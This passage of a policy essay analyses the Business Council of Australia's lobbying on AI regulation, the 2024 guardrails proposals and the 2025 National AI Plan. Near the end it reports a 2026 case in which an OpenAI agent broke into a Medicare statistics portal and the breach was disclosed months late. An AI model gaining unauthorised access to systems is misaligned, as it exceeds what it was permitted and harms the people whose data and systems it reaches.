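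Still, the respondents were predicting the effects of a draft law that many of them would have to obey. The BCA rightly described the results as expectations. It was less careful when it wrote that the Act "is creating duplication" in the EU, since it also said the text was not yet final. It said that major businesses had decided against launching products in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, but did not name any.

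### Mining trucks, chess programs and cookie banners

The BCA's examples of over-broad rules are more persuasive than its statistics, though they support narrower conclusions than it drew. It opposed the high-risk label for automated vehicles and argued that mines and farms, which are strictly regulated, already run them safely and often use them to keep workers away from danger. A rule that delayed such vehicles could therefore make work less safe.

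This is a good reason to treat a fenced mine differently from a public road, but not to call the vehicles low-risk, because strict regulation can give a dangerous machine a good safety record. The Productivity Commission generally opposes technology-specific rules, but it cites motor vehicles as an example of where Australia needs them. A model must meet national design rules before anyone can import it.

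The BCA's objection about chess programs and spam filters is almost entirely right. The BCA also worried that having to explain a chess program could force its developers to reveal something useful to competitors. But the government could fix both problems by dropping the requirements for the lowest tier, without changing the rest of the framework.

The comparison with cookie banners applies only to some notices. People would soon ignore a message about AI on every shopping site and search page, but a letter refusing a loan arrives once, and the applicant has a reason to read it. The proposal covered uses that materially affect people, so a narrow definition of "materially" would answer most of the objection.

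The BCA's other example was the sudden bans on ChatGPT in schools across most of the country, which it called a knee-jerk reaction. Governments imposed those bans without an AI Act, so relying on existing powers evidently doesn't prevent hasty rules about a particular technology.

### Tasks and jobs

The BCA expected calls to protect jobs by restricting AI, and urged the government to resist them. It argued that AI would change the tasks within jobs "rather than driving unemployment", and cited research it had commissioned from the consultancy AlphaBeta. But changing tasks can still reduce employment. If AI saves a team of ten people a fifth of their time, the employer can keep all ten and get more work done, or cut two jobs without reducing output.

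The Tech Council's forecast depends on what employers do with the freed time. The researchers wrote that Australia would get the full benefits only if net employment stayed steady, and they excluded hours that would not move to other work. Because they assumed that most of the freed time would stay productive, the A$115 billion is not independent evidence that jobs are safe.

Jobs and Skills Australia, the federal workforce agency, partly supported the BCA in August 2025. According to the Productivity Commission, the agency found that generative AI was more likely to assist with tasks than automate them in most occupations. But the agency's modelling predicted job losses at first, followed by additional jobs. EY forecast a net gain of 36,000–44,000 jobs over a decade, well under 1% of Australian employment, with small losses in agriculture and mining.

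Black went further in July 2026, saying that AI had already led to more jobs and citing federal reporting that employment was rising across all sectors. That counts against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but it doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because employment also rises with population and demand. The losses in the Jobs and Skills Australia modelling were relative to an economy without AI, so employment could grow in every sector and still be lower than it would have been without AI.

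National totals also don't show who loses. The Finance Sector Union told a Senate inquiry that workers whom AI replaces are unlikely to move into the new AI jobs, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*. Other witnesses feared that AI would take over the simple work that gets people into an industry. The BCA sensibly proposed preparing workers for change, but its submission did not say who should pay for retraining or what should happen to people whose retraining fails.

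### Whether rules would build trust

The main counter-argument is that distrust also slows adoption, so good rules could raise productivity. The Tech Council of Australia itself listed developing trust among the challenges for adoption, and cited research in which only a third of Australians trusted AI and fewer than half thought its benefits outweighed its risks. A Stanford University index cited by the Productivity Commission also placed Australia among the countries least optimistic about AI.

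The BCA conceded part of this in 2023, writing that "well-designed laws can create certainty and trust". Black said in 2026 that public concerns were genuine. The BCA is therefore arguing more about the design of rules than about whether rules help or hurt in general. The Productivity Commission similarly held that consistent regulation can promote trust and make businesses more willing to invest, while burdensome regulation can stifle innovation.

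But distrust does not seem to have kept Australians from using AI. In a 21-country Ipsos survey for Google, 49% of Australians had used AI in the past year, compared with an average of 48%. People may use a chatbot they distrust because it is convenient, and still object when a bank or hospital uses AI on them. The surveys give governments a reason to address public concerns, but neither they nor the BCA's figures measure how a new law would affect adoption.

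## The mandatory guardrails debate and its outcome

The Australian Government issued its interim response to the 2023 submissions in January 2024. It listed low trust and regulatory uncertainty among the barriers to using AI. It also accepted several of the BCA's points, saying it would take a risk-based approach, leave low-risk uses largely alone, and build on existing requirements in high-risk sectors that already had them. It had not decided whether to amend existing laws or write a new one.

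The government did not share the BCA's view that existing law was nearly enough. Submissions had identified at least ten legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying. The government also thought that AI's speed and scale could make some harms irreversible, so an AI-specific response might be necessary. It promised to consult on mandatory safeguards for high-risk systems and, in the meantime, to write a voluntary safety standard with industry.

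Industry groups mostly wanted the government to strengthen or explain existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act. This division continued through the next consultation.

### The 2024 proposals paper

In September 2024 the industry department published its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to:

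1. publish who is accountable for the system and how the organisation will comply;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data;
4. test it before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make human oversight possible;
6. tell people about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content;
7. let affected people challenge the results;
8. share information with other firms in the supply chain;
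9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. complete an assessment certifying that they comply.

The department gave automated CV screening as an example of a high-risk use. An employer using the biased hiring tool described earlier would therefore have had to tell applicants about the tool and give them a way to contest a rejection. The employer or the supplier would have had to test the tool before it was used. Probably none of the ten duties would have applied to software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets.

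The department defined high-risk uses by principles instead of a list. An organisation would consider whether its system could harm people's rights, health, safety or legal position, groups of people, or the economy, society or environment. It would then consider how severe and widespread that harm could be. A list is easier to follow, but it can catch harmless uses, which is why the EU had needed exemptions. Principles can miss harmful uses, because each organisation judges its own system. Some of the 2023 submissions had warned that companies assessing themselves would underestimate the risk.

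This version addressed two of the BCA's complaints about the 2023 draft. It dropped the requirements for spam filters and chess programs. It also allowed a person to review and reverse a system's decisions later when real-time human involvement would be impractical or even make the system less reliable.

The department proposed applying the guardrails to every general-purpose AI model (a model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many tasks), because nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model. Developers would also have to look for dangerous capabilities and tell the government when they trained the most powerful models. The proposal was very broad, since its definition covered small, weak models as well as the most capable ones, but the department asked whether to use a narrower test, such as the amount of computing used in training.

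### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department offered three legal options:

| Option | What Parliament would do | Who would enforce it | Main drawback the department saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amend existing laws | Add guardrails to each relevant law | Existing regulators | Slow and uneven, with gaps between sectors |
| Framework law | Define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend other laws to apply them | Existing regulators | Reaches no further than the amended laws, so it may miss developers |
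| Standalone AI Act | Impose the guardrails directly across the economy | A new AI regulator, or an existing one with wider powers | Possible duplication, plus the cost of setting up a regulator |

A framework law could define the bias test for the hiring tool, but employers would not have to run the test until Parliament also amended discrimination or employment law to require it. A standalone Act would impose that duty directly, and an AI regulator could demand the results.

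The standalone Act differed somewhat from the overlapping statute the BCA had warned about in 2023, because the department suggested letting sector laws take precedence wherever they gave equal protection. A Canadian bill took the same approach to medical devices, but it lapsed in January 2025 when Canada's Parliament was prorogued.

### The responses

The department received more than 300 submissions, according to its *Published responses* page. The BCA later summarised its main request as a transparent and thorough review of current legislation to find AI-related gaps, a position little changed from 2023. In November 2024 it also urged regulators to take a light touch and rely on existing rules as much as possible, Cain (2024) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* for the Australian Financial Review. Bran Black described the choice as between something like the EU and Canadian model and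 "one that is more flexible".

The request for a review was reasonable, because the government was designing new duties before it had finished checking the existing ones. It had only just put A$4.2 million towards reviewing health, consumer and copyright law. But it did have evidence to act on, since the department had listed specific weaknesses that submissions identified, including the difficulty of proving harm when a company controls all the information about its system.

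Other economic and business bodies varied more than the BCA's language might suggest. The Productivity Commission argued in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) for regulation that enables AI adoption. In its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), the employers' federation Ai Group commended the government for being proactive but worried about undue burdens, especially on small firms. The company directors' institute, the AICD (2024), was closer to the middle, as it wanted incentives to develop and use AI but agreed that bias, fabricated outputs and systems that nobody can explain could cause harm.

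Three other groups wanted binding rules across the economy. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended a standalone AI Act and a plan to build up Australia's own AI capabilities. The telecommunications consumer group ACCAN made the same recommendation in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) and added that the regulator must be independent and well resourced. CHOICE also backed economy-wide laws, with guardrails throughout the supply chain.

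A Senate committee on adopting AI took the same side on 26 November 2024. Its first recommendation was a dedicated, economy-wide law for high-risk uses of AI. It also wanted the definition of high-risk AI to include a non-exhaustive list of uses and to cover general-purpose models. Senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, dissented. They wanted a policy that protected national security and democratic institutions without limiting AI's contribution to jobs and productivity.

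### The BCA's terms in 2025

In *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* (June 2025), the Business Council of Australia (BCA) still wanted the government to enforce existing laws and review them for gaps first, which it said the government had not yet done adequately. But it now named the kind of law it would accept if the review found "clear and compelling evidence" of shortcomings: framework legislation, with shared definitions and common guardrails that existing regulators would apply in their own sectors.

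This is close to the department's framework option and is a larger concession than anything in the 2023 submission. The BCA limited this concession by proposing that companies identify their own high-risk applications and that the law regulate those applications, not the underlying models. It criticised the EU for putting duties on developers of general-purpose AI.

The BCA also proposed an AI safety institute to develop standards, test systems and do research. It would have statutory independence and funding from government and industry, but would not be a regulator.

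Some of the supporting evidence was weak. The BCA wrote that existing legislation solves "perhaps 80 per cent" of potential issues. It took this figure from a Senate hearing transcript, so the figure is a spoken estimate rather than the result of a review. The BCA also wrote that EU rules had delayed Meta's Llama 4 models by 18 months. Meta had released Llama 4 only two months before the BCA published its report, so nobody could yet have observed an 18-month delay.

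The BCA also applied its demand for proof unevenly. It wanted a full review before Parliament imposed new duties on AI, but it asked for a new copyright exception for AI training without such a review. It proposed moving the copyright work away from the Attorney-General's Department, which it thought was too focused on potential harms.

### The National AI Plan

The Productivity Commission then independently supported the BCA's preferred sequence. In its interim report of August 2025, it advised the government to finish reviewing existing laws, pause the mandatory guardrails until then, and treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. The Business Council of Australia's *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation* welcomed the commission's advice on existing laws and said that nearly 30 industry groups backed its approach. The advice was closer to what the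 BCA had wanted since 2023 than "middle ground" suggests.

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a summary for MinterEllison (Burrett, Gordon and McQuillen, 2025), reports that the government would not introduce a standalone AI Act and would instead consider where existing laws needed strengthening, with a focus on high-risk AI. The government pointed to the plan when it responded to the Senate committee that had recommended a dedicated law.

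Business groups praised the Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) before its release for avoiding strict rules, Mizen (2025) reported in the Australian Financial Review. But the government warned of tough intervention if employers behaved badly. In the plan, it made protecting workplace rights one measure of success and promised to bring unions and business together on AI skills and training.

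The BCA objected mainly to these passages. In the BCA's *National AI Plan an important step forward*, Black called for a comprehensive gap analysis of existing workplace protections before anyone proposed expanding them. The BCA cited a New South Wales bill as an example of poor regulation because it would give unions broad new rights of access to workplace systems, including personal data. The BCA argued that safety law already required employers to ensure their technology was safe.

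The privacy concern is legitimate, but a union can't easily tell whether a rostering or monitoring system is safe without examining it. The rejected job applicant had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The BCA's preferred answer was training. It also issued voluntary guidance with examples from its members, which it announced in *Business Council launches guide to help businesses adopt AI responsibly*.

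### The Medicare breach and the return to regulation

The light-touch settlement lasted about seven months, until the government announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI in July 2026. Black made his remarks about the cost of regulation the same month.

By then an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for Medicare statistics. The breach happened in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee, which reported the following month. He acknowledged that the company should have alerted the government sooner and promised that it would report incidents immediately, according to Dynamic Business'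 *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

On 10 November Albanese released the plan for a safety regulator and the findings of a review of the breach, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). Companies would have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models, Business Standard reported. The regulator would enforce legislated standards on every company that develops the most advanced ("frontier") AI models and wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

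EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) describes a rapid review that made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. The reviewers also raised possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

The BCA's 2025 framework would probably not have covered the breach, because it limited regulation to high-risk applications and no Australian hospital or agency had chosen to use the agent in a high-risk setting. The 2024 proposal to cover all general-purpose models would have applied to OpenAI, though testing might not have prevented the breach. Australian law already prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but these offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, a test that is hard to apply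 to an autonomous agent.

The government could therefore argue that it now has the evidence of a gap that the BCA always asked for. The BCA could reply that one incident with minor direct effects does not justify a new regulator, or that amending criminal law would be enough. That reply is weaker on the three-month delay, because a duty to report incidents would address it directly. The plan still conflicts with the BCA's 2025 positions that the safety body should not regulate and that developers of general-purpose models should have no special duties.

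### How much the BCA influenced the outcome

The BCA said it was pleased that the National AI Plan "picks up many of the actions we've advocated". It listed seven, including skills, data centres, research, a safety institute and the decision against a standalone AI Act. The plan does overlap with the BCA's proposals, but most of these items are too common to show that the BCA influenced it. Few governments would publish an AI plan without mentioning skills or research. The BCA noted in its June 2025 report that Australia had already committed to creating a safety institute when it signed international declarations in 2023 and 2024.

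The decision against a standalone Act is the outcome most likely to reflect the BCA's influence, because the government had seriously considered one and the BCA had opposed it consistently for more than two years. But the department had itself listed amending existing laws as an option, and many other industry groups favoured it. The Productivity Commission had recommended much the same approach, and its advice probably carried more weight because it does not represent companies. The industry minister had also changed, from Ed Husic, who proposed the guardrails, to Tim Ayres, who released the plan.

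Better evidence of the BCA's influence would be a minister citing its argument as a reason for the decision, or distinctive wording from its report reappearing in the plan. The BCA's statement on the plan contains neither. It shows that the BCA's position and the plan shared broad themes, and a lobby group has an incentive to present such agreement to its members as success.

The 2024 proposals paper dropped the duties for spam filters, which the BCA had criticised. The change may not have been due to the BCA, because many other submissions had also asked the government to leave low-risk uses alone.

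The government refused the copyright exception the BCA wanted and kept the references to workplace rights that the BCA disliked. The BCA may well have strengthened a position that much of industry and the Productivity Commission already held, but it did not get its way where creators or unions strongly opposed it.

The BCA's opposition to regulating models did not prevent the government from changing course in 2026. But the November plan targets frontier developers such as OpenAI, while most of the BCA's members buy AI from others. The 2024 guardrails would have imposed duties on a bank or retailer using a high-risk system, and the plan for a frontier regulator does not revive those duties.
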